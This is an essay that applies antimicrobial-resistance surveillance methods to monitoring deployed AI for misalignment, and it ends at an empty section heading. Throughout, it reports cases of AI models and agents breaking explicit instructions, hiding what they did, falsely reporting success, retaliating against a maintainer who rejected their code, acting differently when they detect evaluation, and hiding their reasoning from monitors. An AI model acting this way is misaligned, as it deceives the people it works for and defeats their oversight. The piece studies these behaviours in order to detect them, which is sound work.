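# Surveillance for emerging misalignment in deployed AI, and what antimicrobial surveillance can teach it

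## How resistance surveillance works and what it would mean for AI

In 2026, OpenAI staff began limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long stretches, and the model did things that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. In one task, it was told to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but it published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring, and then restored staff access.

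Researchers call this kind of behaviour misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something its developer or user did not want. Misalignment excludes misuse, where a person asks for the harm, and plain error, such as a wrong date in a summary. A failure mode is a recurring way a model goes wrong, such as deleting files against instructions or flattering users into harm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines a deployed model as one in at least partial working operation. OpenAI's internal release therefore counts, even though the public never had the model.

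Public health has had a similar problem with antibiotic resistance for decades. Resistance often appears only after doctors have started prescribing an antibiotic, and the first resistant infections look like ordinary ones. Someone has to notice them while few people have them. Public health does this through surveillance, which means continuously collecting, analyzing and sharing data on a whole population of cases in order to act on it. How much of this method would carry over to AI depends on its details.

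### Surveillance, evaluation and blocking

Developers evaluate a model before release to decide whether to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had got worse at telling users truthfully what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before going ahead (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). Users never encountered the fault, so there were no cases for surveillance to collect.

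Problems are easiest to catch in testing before release, but some will not show up there. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that short tests can miss behaviour that develops over long tasks, repeated exchanges or conflicting instructions. Tests can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will probably not appear in a test of 10,000, but it will occur about ten times in every million conversations after release.

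A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads a model's inputs and outputs and flags suspect ones. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for developers, describes a monitor for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. This monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions without holding up each step, and it can block the agent by stopping the conversation. OpenAI warns that it can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

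A stop like this protects one user. It becomes part of surveillance only if someone counts the stops, reads some of the conversations the monitor let through, checks whether the same thing is happening elsewhere, and can get the model changed. Similarly, a doctor who switches a patient to a second antibiotic after the first fails helps that patient, but no one else learns that the first drug failed.

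### From one patient to a change of treatment

Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is the ability of a microbe to survive a drug that used to kill it or stop its growth. Gonorrhoea is a good disease to follow through the surveillance system because the bacterium that causes it has become resistant to so many drugs. Doctors began treating it with sulfonamides in 1936, but resistance had made them ineffective by 1945, according to the review *Cephalosporin Resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae*. Doctors then turned to penicillin, but by the 1980s they had to replace that too in many places.

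Resistance surveillance starts when a man with symptoms comes to a clinic. A clinician takes a sample, and a laboratory grows the bacteria from it to produce an isolate, which resistance laboratories test. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run the Gonococcal Isolate Surveillance Project since 1986. Each participating clinic supplies isolates from up to the first 25 men with gonorrhea each month, and in 2014 CDC had 27 such sites. Taking the first 25 gives clinic staff little opportunity to select cases that look interesting.

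The laboratory then tests susceptibility by finding the minimum inhibitory concentration of each drug, which is the lowest concentration that stops the isolate growing. CDC's *Gonococcal Isolate Surveillance Project (GISP) Profiles* lists seven drugs in the 2023 and 2024 panel, which still included penicillin. A concentration means little by itself, so CDC's *Gonococcal Isolate Surveillance Project (GISP)* has laboratories interpret the figures using criteria from one standards body, the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute. The laboratories send the results to CDC, which pools them.

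The World Health Organization coordinates surveillance internationally through the Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS), which it launched in 2015. Countries use a common method to submit results from samples that doctors already take to treat patients. A separate module covers emerging resistance.

Resistance surveillance matters because it changes what doctors prescribe. WHO and CDC recommend changing treatment once resistance to a drug passes five per cent, according to *Cephalosporin Resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae*. In 2007 CDC stopped recommending fluoroquinolones, a class of antibiotics, for gonorrhoea because of resistant strains. That left cephalosporins as the only class available, according to CDC's *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021*. CDC lists eleven years between 1989 and 2021 in which the project's data directly informed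 its treatment advice.

The record also has a gap, because CDC stopped testing isolates against cefixime in 2007 and didn't resume until 2009. Cefixime was one of the last usable drugs, and testing lapsed at about the time doctors came to depend on its class, the cephalosporins. The concentration of cefixime needed to stop the bacteria was rising between 2006 and 2011.

A smaller programme shows the whole chain. *Drug-resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae in Michigan* (Macomber, Boehme and colleagues, 2005) describes how eleven laboratories sent in 1,122 isolates between January 2003 and September 2004. Tests found two separate clusters of resistance to quinolones, the family that includes fluoroquinolones, one among young heterosexual people and one among older men who have sex with men. Local treatment advice changed, and the paper credits the change with limiting the spread. It also notes that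 surveillance was becoming harder because many clinics had moved to molecular tests, which detect gonorrhoea without growing it and so leave no isolate to test. Investigators face much the same problem when a user complains about a chatbot but no conversation was saved.

Good surveillance data do not always lead to action, and when they do, the action can be slow. *Integrated surveillance for antimicrobial resistance* (Aenishaenslin, Parmley and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian programme that in the early 2000s linked resistant *Salmonella* in people to chicken sold in shops. The poultry industry gradually cut its use of antibiotics, and resistant infections began a sustained decline in 2014, roughly a decade after the finding. One evaluation put the programme's benefits at between 2.3 and 10.9 times its costs. In England, researchers who interviewed people involved in the national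 system found that it produced new knowledge but led to few concrete actions.

### Passive, active and sentinel surveillance

Surveillance systems differ mostly in who finds the cases. In passive surveillance, hospitals and laboratories send in the data they have. This costs little, but the data are unlikely to be complete, timely or representative, according to the US National Academies' *Combating Antimicrobial Resistance and Protecting the Miracle of Modern Medicine* (2022). In active surveillance, public health staff contact the institutions and collect the cases themselves, which takes more labour but produces fuller data on a predictable timetable. CDC has done this since the 1990s for five kinds of invasive bacteria, and the data showed which groups in certain states had a higher risk of catching MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus, outside hospital.

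Sentinel surveillance, which can be active or passive, closely monitors a few sites chosen in advance to stand in for a whole country. Officials get a steady series of data from the same places, but they miss people who never go there. The American gonorrhoea project is a sentinel system built on urethral samples from men. In 2017, 31 years after the project began, CDC added throat, rectal and cervical samples at some clinics, partly to find out whether resistance was developing in the throat or rectum.

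AI has rough versions of both passive and active surveillance. User complaints and developers' voluntary disclosures are passive. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour and said it would publish such reports regularly (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*). These reports cover only what someone at the company noticed, and without a figure for total use they can't be used to calculate a rate. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a more active approach at OpenAI, in which a reasoning model goes through real conversations and uses people's responses to find where the deployed model went wrong.

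The internal release described at the start closely resembles a sentinel site because it has a small, known group of users, is heavily monitored, and can be paused. It also shares a sentinel site's weakness, which is that it can miss problems that mainly affect people outside the group. For example, a software company's own staff are unlikely to reveal that a model flatters lonely people in ways that lead them to harm.

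### Matching the parts

| Resistance surveillance | AI surveillance | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Transcript: the full record of one conversation or agent task | A laboratory can test an isolate again; a replayed transcript may not go wrong a second time |
| Susceptibility test | Full review of the transcript, by a person or a strong model, against written criteria | Laboratories share criteria for resistance; AI reviewers mostly do not |
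| Clinic | Deployment: one product or customer for which the model works | Clinics see different strains; many deployments run the same model |
| Change of treatment | Rollback to an earlier version of the model, or a corrected one | A rollback can reach every user of a hosted model at once |

The match between a transcript and an isolate is probably the weakest of these. An isolate is the living organism, and a laboratory can test a new drug on it years later. A transcript is only a record of what happened once. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations to test new safeguards, it cautioned that the model would not necessarily repeat its misaligned actions, because of randomness and imperfections in the reconstructed environments. To confirm a case, reviewers may have to keep the exact model version, instructions and tools along with the transcript, and run the same situation many times.

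### Where the comparison fails

Resistant bacteria spread from person to person, which gives health officials some time and means that early cases tend to cluster, as they did in Michigan. A developer can update every copy of a model at once, so a new failure mode can reach every user in an afternoon. AI surveillance would therefore need to record the model version with every case, count time from the release date, and check most heavily just after each update. The speed of updates is also a reason to release each one to a small share of users first, so that any new failure starts slowly, as an infection does. Monitoring each deployment separately is still worthwhile, because each gives the model its own instructions and tools, and a fault may show up in only one of them.

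A laboratory can test only microbes that a clinician sampled and someone managed to grow. AI developers can log nearly everything that happens on their own servers, but they have too few reviewers to read it all. The obvious design is to run a monitor that uses little compute over all the traffic and fully review a small fraction.

A developer may not know what a business customer is doing with its model unless the customer passes the information on, and Rao and colleagues cite privacy law and commitments to customers as further obstacles to sharing logs. Stripping out personal details helps, but it can make the data harder to interpret. The National Academies discuss anonymised results from a diagnostics company's machines in 29 laboratories. These ranked the common gut infections much as CDC's own data did, but without patients' ages and medical histories it was hard to tell what many of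 the findings meant for public health. Surveillance of AI therefore needs reports from users and from the firms that deploy the model, as well as logs.

Bacteria don't behave better because a laboratory is testing them, but AI models might. Some models have detected that they were under evaluation, so they may act differently in ordinary use. Rao and colleagues record this as a concern but give no rate for it. If models do act differently, staged tests will make them look safer than they are. Surveillance would then have to rely on reviewing records of real work afterwards, so that nothing in the model's input reveals the check. Comparing the failure rate in tests with the rate in use would also help, because a large gap would be evidence of the problem. Reading the model's written reasoning is of limited help, as CSIS cites work from Anthropic and OpenAI suggesting that future models may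 learn to omit or hide parts of it.

CDC could stop recommending fluoroquinolones but could not recall the resistant bacteria, whereas a developer can take a model out of service. This seems to justify acting on weaker evidence than a health agency would want, because a mistaken pause interrupts service for some days, while giving up an antibiotic removes one of very few. A 5 per cent threshold would be too high for AI, since nobody would keep using a coding agent that deleted their files in one task out of twenty. Pausing is only a useful option if, before any alarm, someone already has the authority to do it and the developer has an older version ready to run.

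Withdrawing a model has limits too. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and one participant in NIST's workshops called such models "impossible to retract". The effects of a failure can also outlast the model. OpenAI quickly closed its model's GitHub submission to a public contest, but other entries had already built on it, including one from a model made by Anthropic, a competitor.

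### What practitioners found missing

The report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, describes how much of this surveillance system existed for AI. The authors worked at NIST, most of them at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 people. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250 participants. The authors also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

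They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether its outputs are good and people can understand it
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and policies
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing"

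Misalignment has no heading of its own. Flattery of users comes under human factors, deception and scheming come under security, and a gradual change in behaviour would fit most naturally under functionality. If a company divided its monitoring this way, three teams could each be tracking only part of the same failure mode.

Compared with the gonorrhoea project, practitioners named gaps at every stage of the process. They had no trusted standards for methods and were often unsure what to measure. They lacked reliable reference data for judging whether an output was right, and people could not review outputs as fast as new releases came out. There was no central body to receive reports, companies had little incentive to make them, and which incidents were noticed depended heavily on news coverage. One participant did not know what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. A resistance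 laboratory in the same position would have no agreed criteria, no CDC to report to and no treatment guideline to change.

These are opinions recorded in the organisers' notes, and many came from people invited because they already worked on monitoring. They are good evidence of what such people find lacking in their work, but not of how many developers monitor their models, or how well. The literature review also stops at June 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

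US agencies have since partly filled the gaps. In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency (CISA), set out ten voluntary practices. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The following month, NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as future work ("SI", for super intelligence, is the agencies' current term for AI).

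## Deciding what counts as a case and confirming it

Before they start counting, epidemiologists write a case definition, a standard set of criteria for deciding whether someone has the condition. Without one, cases can appear to rise because one hospital has begun to include milder illness. CDC's *Lesson 6*, a training text on investigating outbreaks, recommends simple and objective criteria, such as three or more loose bowel movements a day, with limits on time, place and person. Investigators must apply the criteria in the same way to everyone.

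Small changes in the criteria can change who counts as a case. In 1989 officials faced a new illness that combined severe muscle pain with a surplus of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. They first counted anyone with at least 2,000 eosinophils per cubic millimetre and no other known cause. Later they lowered the threshold to 1,000 but also required muscle pain bad enough to interfere with daily life. CDC gives trainees seven patients to classify under both definitions. Four patients meet each definition, but the second excludes one patient who met the first and includes one who didn't, so the total alone would show no change.

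CDC also warns against writing the suspected cause into the case definition. If investigators think that people in the west wing of a building are at greater risk, they should count illness in the whole building and then compare the wings. A developer who suspects that long tasks make agents disobedient should likewise count disobedience in tasks of every length. If the definition covers only long tasks, the data can't show whether length matters.

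### Suspected, probable and confirmed

Early evidence is usually incomplete, so epidemiologists grade cases by how sure they are. In the definition of meningococcal disease that CDC reproduces, a suspected case has a sudden fever and at least one other sign, such as a stiff neck. It becomes probable if the spinal fluid is cloudy, or if it is linked to a confirmed case during an epidemic. Only a laboratory result can confirm it. Some cases stay probable because the doctor never orders the test.

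The definition for gonorrhoea is closer to what AI needs, because it concerns a treatment that seems to have failed. *Managing incidents of ceftriaxone-resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae in England* (2022), from England's public health agency, UKHSA, covers patients who have had the recommended dose of the cephalosporin ceftriaxone. Treatment failure is probable if the patient returns for a check or still has symptoms, tests positive again after a set interval, and does not appear to have been reinfected. It is confirmed if the national reference laboratory also finds resistance to the drug.

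Reinfection makes treatment failure hard to confirm, because a new infection from a partner looks just like a drug that didn't work. An earlier case definition from England's gonorrhoea surveillance programme, GRASP's *Working case definition for treatment failure*, relied on the patient denying any sexual contact since treatment. It also recommended, ideally, comparing the bacteria from before and after treatment to see whether they were the same strain. Someone investigating an AI agent has a similar problem when a user says the agent lied unprompted.

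### A definition for hidden disobedience

Consider an agent that acts against an explicit instruction and hides it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Nobody can observe a goal directly, so a definition meant for counting should rest on what the agent did and what it reported. One possible version is:

| Grade | What reviewers establish | Evidence they need |
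|---|---|---|
| Suspected | An agent appears to have broken an explicit instruction and hidden it | A user's report, a screenshot or a monitor's flag |
| Probable | The instruction was in force; the agent broke it, had evidence of having done so, and concealed it; nobody asked for this, and error is a less likely explanation | The full transcript, including every tool call and its result, and the system prompt |
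| Confirmed | All of the above, and the behaviour recurs | Reruns by an independent reviewer on the same model version, with the same instructions and tools |

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that an operator, the person or firm that sets up the agent, gives the model before a conversation starts. Concealment covers giving a false account of the action, leaving it out of a report that should have mentioned it, and removing traces of it.

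An incident counts as a case only if the agent had evidence of what it did, which separates hiding from ignorance. An agent that reports success because a command failed silently has made a mistake. If the log shows that the agent received an error message and still reported success, its report contradicts the evidence it had. Reviewers can check this without deciding what the model intended.

Confirming a case may take many reruns. If the behaviour occurs in 10% of runs of a given situation, twenty reruns still have a 12% chance of missing it. If it occurs in 1% of runs, reviewers need about 300 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The model may also behave better if the rebuilt environment looks like a test. A well-documented case that reviewers can't reproduce should therefore still be graded as probable, with the number of reruns on record. A probable grade shouldn't stop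 a developer from acting on the case, particularly if the harm was serious.

### Borderline events

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to clear out temporary files and leave everything else alone. The agent gets a path wrong, deletes a folder of source code, and tells the user. This is plain error, because the agent broke the instruction by mistake and was open about it. Now suppose the tool log shows that the agent saw the folder was gone and then told the user that nothing else had changed. The deletion might still be an accident, but the wrong path doesn't explain the false report, so the event should count as at least a suspected case until reviewers have read the whole transcript.

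Shaffer Shane and colleagues instruct the language model that grades their incidents to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. This makes sense for a published count, which loses credibility if it includes ordinary bugs. A developer looking for the first signs of a new failure mode would do better to keep the doubtful events as suspected cases, since later events may help explain them.

It is easy to miss from a screenshot that the user prompted the behaviour. The image may show an agent admitting that it faked its test results, but not the earlier message telling it to do so. Shaffer Shane and colleagues trust public share links more, because they show much more of the conversation and users can't doctor them. Reviewers also need to see the system prompt, in case the operator asked for the deception, and to exclude deliberate tests by staff. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's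 monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, many of them caused by its own staff trying to provoke bad behaviour.

Role-play usually doesn't meet the case definition because nothing happens outside the conversation. If a user asks a model to play a rogue AI and it says it has copied itself to another server, the tool log will have no record of the copying. But an agent with tools might, in character, delete real files despite a system prompt instruction to protect them, and then deny it. If the user asked only for a story, the role-play doesn't explain the deletion.

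The matplotlib case shows how much can remain uncertain even when a lot of evidence is public. In early 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. A maintainer, Shambaugh, rejected it, and the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the project required a human in the loop for new code and that he had set this task aside for beginners.

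The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and released the file that set the agent's personality, which included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh also found from public activity data that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous work. That is good evidence that a program was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it instructions at any point. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

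Under the definition above, this is not a case. The post arguably broke the rule about not being an asshole, though other lines in the file encouraged a fight. But the agent hid nothing. It published the attack and linked to it from the discussion of its rejected code. The incident would fit better as a suspected case of another failure mode, retaliation against a person who blocks a task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave it 8 out of 9, the highest score in their collection, but their scale also covers open misaligned behaviour. Both classifications are defensible, but counts based on the two should not be added together.

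To determine the cause, reviewers would need the operator's messages to the agent, a dated history of the personality file (which the agent could edit itself), and a record of which model wrote the post. The operator had switched among several models from different companies, so outsiders don't know which one to rerun. The cause matters for surveillance because it determines the remedy. If the operator ordered the attack, it was misuse and the remedy lies with the operator; if not, a developer may have a model to fix. Shambaugh argues that the cause hardly matters to the public, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way.

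### Why most flags are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when the failure is rare. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations and hides disobedience in one of every 100,000, or 100 in total. A monitor that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

| Stage | Real cases | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
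|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Independent second check (catches 90%, wrongly passes 1%) | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

People can read the 181 conversations left after the second check, but the two stages together have missed 19 of the 100 real cases. Improving the first monitor's detection to 100% would add only ten real flags, whereas cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 9,000 false ones. The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common the failure is. If it occurred in one in 1,000 conversations, about 47% of the first monitor's flags would be correct.

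Antimicrobial surveillance also needs a separate check to catch false alarms and missed cases. Between January 2021 and June 2022, UKHSA found 53 isolates that local laboratories had reported as resistant to ceftriaxone but that the national laboratory had never received. Follow-up showed that 34 of these reports were wrong, mostly because of transcription errors, and that only two isolates were truly resistant. The other 17 were no longer available to test. The national laboratory also confirmed resistance in nine other isolates that were missing from the reporting system.

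The table's figure of 100 false alarms holds only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. The second check's error rate must stay at 1% on the 10,000 conversations that the first monitor wrongly flagged, which are much harder to classify than average. Many might be security exercises or fiction about deceitful machines, and a similar language model with a similar prompt will probably flag them too. If it wrongly flags half of them, reviewers receive 5,000 false alarms along with the 81 real cases, and fewer than 2% of the flags are real.

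Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared nine language models' scores for 52 posts with human scores, and found that no pair of models did better than the best one alone. Shared mistakes would produce that result, but so would averaging a strong model with a weaker one. Each model also gave similar scores when it scored the same posts again, so running one monitor twice adds little information.

A second check is more likely to be independent of the first if it uses different evidence. Two weeks after treatment for gonorrhoea, a molecular test can still pick up genetic material left behind by a cured infection. Repeating the test the same day would probably give the same wrong answer, so when no bacteria grow from the sample, UKHSA suggests considering another molecular test a week later. Reviewers could compare an agent's report with the state of the files, or ask the user what happened. A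 team should measure the second check's error rate on a sample of the first monitor's known false alarms, because the rate on ordinary conversations will look too low.

### Too narrow, too wide, and how to change

A narrow case definition can miss many cases, as China's first definitions of COVID-19 did. In mid-January 2020, a confirmed case needed a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets, several signs of viral pneumonia, and a full genome sequence. Officials issued seven versions of the definition in under two months. In *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimated that three of the changes multiplied the share of infections detected by 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2. China had reported 55,508 confirmed cases by 20 February, but would have found about 232,000 if it had used the fifth version from the start and done enough testing.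 Part of the rise in reported cases came from the changes in definition, so the figures also overstated how fast the epidemic was growing.

Requiring a link to Wuhan was especially harmful because it hid spread elsewhere. A case definition for AI misalignment could have the same flaw if it describes only the known form of a failure. For example, if it covers only agents that claim to have run tests they never ran, reviewers will miss an agent that rewrites the tests so that they pass.

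With a wide definition, reviewers get more alerts than they can handle. If a team counted every misleading answer as concealment and its monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, the 10 million conversations would produce 100,000 false alarms. American health departments had a comparable problem with Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, because they had to collect clinical information for each positive laboratory test. *Potential quantitative effect of a laboratory-based approach to Lyme disease surveillance* found that 23% of people with positive tests in ten high-incidence states remained only suspected cases because that information was missing. Some states adopted their own shortcuts, which made their figures hard to compare.

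How broad a case definition should be depends on its purpose. According to CDC, investigators may start with a loose definition to learn how far an outbreak extends, then tighten it to test possible causes, because including false cases can distort that analysis. For AIDS and SARS, officials instead began with a narrow definition so that they could describe the new disease accurately, and could broaden it once they had a laboratory test. If an AI developer grades cases by certainty, it can search widely for suspected cases and still publish a trend based only on confirmed ones.

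Surveillance teams can also check whether a definition is too narrow. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) phrases each count as a question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. For hidden disobedience, the question could be, "Each month, in how many agent tasks with an explicit prohibition does the agent break the prohibition and conceal that it did?" If many incidents match only part of the question, it may be too specific. GRASP similarly asked clinicians to report probable treatment failures even when the bacteria fell below the threshold for resistance, to find out whether the threshold was in the right place.

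Changing a case definition can make counts from before and after the change hard to compare. In 2022, US officials let high-incidence areas count Lyme cases from laboratory evidence alone. Reported cases nationally rose to 68.5% above the 2017–2019 average, an increase that Kugeler, Earley and colleagues attribute mainly to the new method in *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*. In Massachusetts, reported cases rose from an average of 144 a year to 5,052. Researchers had tried to predict the effect by recounting old records from ten states under the new rule. They expected about 1.2 times as many cases in high-incidence states, but the actual figure was 1.7. Much of the gap probably arose because the recount left out some states whose methods already differed too much from the rest, and the biggest increases came in places that had previously changed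 their methods.

An AI developer can do such a recount more easily, because it can apply a new definition to stored transcripts from every deployment. It should record which version of the definition each case was counted under, and apply the old and new versions side by side for a few months. This overlap matters most where privacy rules force the developer to delete old transcripts. Replacing the monitor can also change the count, even if the written criteria stay the same. To measure that effect, the developer can keep a fixed set of transcripts graded by people and test each new monitor on them before deploying it.

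## How many conversations to check

A case definition helps reviewers judge a conversation, but they also need to know how many to check. AI developers have not agreed on a number, and Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as one of the field's open questions.

*Surveillance to maintain the sensitivity of genotype-based antibiotic resistance diagnostics* (Hicks, Kissler and colleagues, 2019) derives a formula for how many infections to check when laboratories test for genes known to cause resistance. These tests are faster than growing the bacteria with the drug, but they miss resistance caused by genes they don't look for. In *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which causes many hospital infections, one mutation became a less reliable sign of ciprofloxacin resistance as more of the bacteria acquired a different group of resistance genes. The corresponding mutation in gonorrhoea stayed reliable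 in samples from 2000 to 2013. A laboratory that uses a gene test therefore has to keep checking it by taking bacteria from some of the infections the test classes as treatable and growing them with the drug.

An AI monitor has the same weakness, because its developer built it to recognise failures that people already knew about. So reviewers need to read in full some of the conversations it let through.

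### The sampling rule

Let *f* be the sampling fraction, the share of cases that get the full test. Any one case of a new variant escapes testing with probability 1 − *f*. If the laboratory picks cases at random, all of the first *N* cases escape with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance *x* of catching at least one is therefore

x = 1 − (1 − f)^N

and the fraction needed for a given chance is

f ≥ 1 − (1 − x)^(1/N)

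For a 95% chance, *f* comes out close to 3/*N* unless *N* is very small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The United States had 555,608 cases of gonorrhoea in 2017. To have a 95% chance of detecting a new kind of resistance within its first 100 cases, laboratories would have to test about 3% of all gonorrhoea cases, which Hicks and colleagues put at 16,669 a year, or 1,390 a month. The American gonorrhoea project, with the 27 clinics it had in 2014, could collect at most 675 isolates a month. Even if those were a random sample, a new variant could reach about 200 cases before the project had a 95% chance of detecting it.

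Suppose an AI model has 10 million conversations a day, and its developer wants a 95% chance of catching a new failure mode within its first 1,000 cases. The rule gives a sampling fraction of about 0.3%, or 30,000 full reviews a day. At ten minutes per review, this would take 625 people working eight-hour days, so strong models would have to do most of the reviewing. The volume is feasible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from about one week in December 2025, seven times what this design needs in a week. But that analysis searched for particular patterns, which is easier than looking for anything that has gone wrong.

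Reviewers also miss some cases. If they recognise only half the cases they read, the developer needs about 60,000 reviews a day for the same protection. Each failure mode also has a 5% chance of exceeding 1,000 cases before it is detected, so if twenty new ones appear, the developer should expect about one to do so.

Stricter targets quickly become impractical. Detection within 100 cases would take about 295,000 reviews a day, and detection within ten would take about 2.6 million, a quarter of all traffic. If one case can do serious damage, as when an agent wipes a company's database, random checks can't be the main defence.

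Because the rule fixes a fraction, the number of reviews has to grow with traffic. Gonorrhoea cases in the United States rose by 18.6% between 2016 and 2017, so laboratories would have needed 18.6% more tests to keep testing the same fraction of cases. Applying the rule also requires knowing the total. CDC aimed to sequence at least 5% of confirmed COVID-19 cases, but according to *Geospatial and demographic patterns of SARS-CoV-2 spread in Massachusetts*, this target became hard to interpret once people were testing at home. An AI developer can count the conversations on its own servers, but not those with copies of an open-weight model running elsewhere.

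### How long detection takes when cases are growing

The sampling rule counts cases, but a developer also wants to know how many days will pass. Suppose a failure mode starts at *N*₀ new cases a day and grows exponentially at a rate *r*. After *t* days there have been (*N*₀/*r*)(e^(*rt*) − 1) cases, and reviewers should have read a fraction *f* of them. The chance that they have read none is e raised to minus that number. Setting this equal to *q*, the chance of a miss that the developer will accept, and solving for *t* gives the version in the paper:

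t = (1/r) ln(1 − r ln(q) / (f N₀))

The paper's methods section uses *N*₀ for the number of existing cases, but in the formula it has to be the rate of new cases, as in the main text. With no growth, the formula reduces to *t* = −ln(*q*)/(*f N*₀). The following table assumes ten new cases a day at the start (*N*₀), a sampling fraction of 0.3% (*f*) and a 5% chance of a miss (*q*).

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Days until a 95% chance of detection | Total cases by then | New cases a day by then |
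|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | about 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.1 a day | 7 days | 24 | about 1,000 | 110 |
| 0.5 a day | 33 hours | 8 | about 1,000 | 510 |

The total is the same in every row because each case has the same 0.3% chance of review, whenever it happens. Faster growth only makes the cases arrive sooner. A developer won't know in advance how fast a failure will spread, but it doesn't need to know this to set the sampling fraction.

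Smooth growth from a few cases is also unusual for AI, because an update can bring a failure to every user at once. If the failure affects one conversation in 100,000, the hypothetical model produces 100 cases on the first day and reaches 1,000 on the tenth. Some failures are far more common. *Who's in Charge?* estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality. At that rate, the hypothetical model would reach 1,000 cases in about three hours, and how fast reviewers could read the sample would matter far more than its size.

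Before launch, a developer can try to estimate *N*₀ for failures it can already describe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a model would misbehave on each of many test queries, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is rough, because with no growth, a tenfold error in *N*₀ turns 100 days into ten or 1,000. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones.

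Detection times vary a lot even when surveillance stays the same. In *Surveillance strategies for the detection of new pathogen variants across epidemiological contexts* (2024), Oliveira Roster, Kissler and colleagues simulated a new COVID-19 variant arriving in New York City. When it arrived just before the existing variant peaked, detection took from 16 to 145 days. Testing more people made little difference unless laboratories also sequenced more samples. An AI developer that logged more conversations but reviewed the same number would probably see as little benefit.

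### What a clean sample proves

On most days reviewers will find no new failure mode, and the developer will want to know how reassuring that is. Statisticians use the rule of three, which states that if *n* checks find no events, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the event's rate is about 3/*n*. This is the sampling rule again, with the number of checks fixed and the rate unknown. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of finding no events in *n* checks would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

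After 30,000 reviews with no sign of a given failure, the developer can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than one conversation in 10,000. With 10 million conversations a day, there could still be up to 1,000 cases among them. Thirty days of clean reviews lower that limit to about 33 cases a day, but the developer has to restart the count whenever the model changes.

The rule comes up often in drug safety, where a company must address side effects that never appeared in its trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. A trial of 300 people with no liver failure gives an upper limit of 1%, which is not an estimate that 1% of patients will get it.

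What a clean result shows also depends on how thoroughly people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients were studied and for how long. If AI reviewers recognise only half the cases, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If they can't recognise the failure at all, a clean sample provides no evidence that it is absent.

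### What the checks are worth

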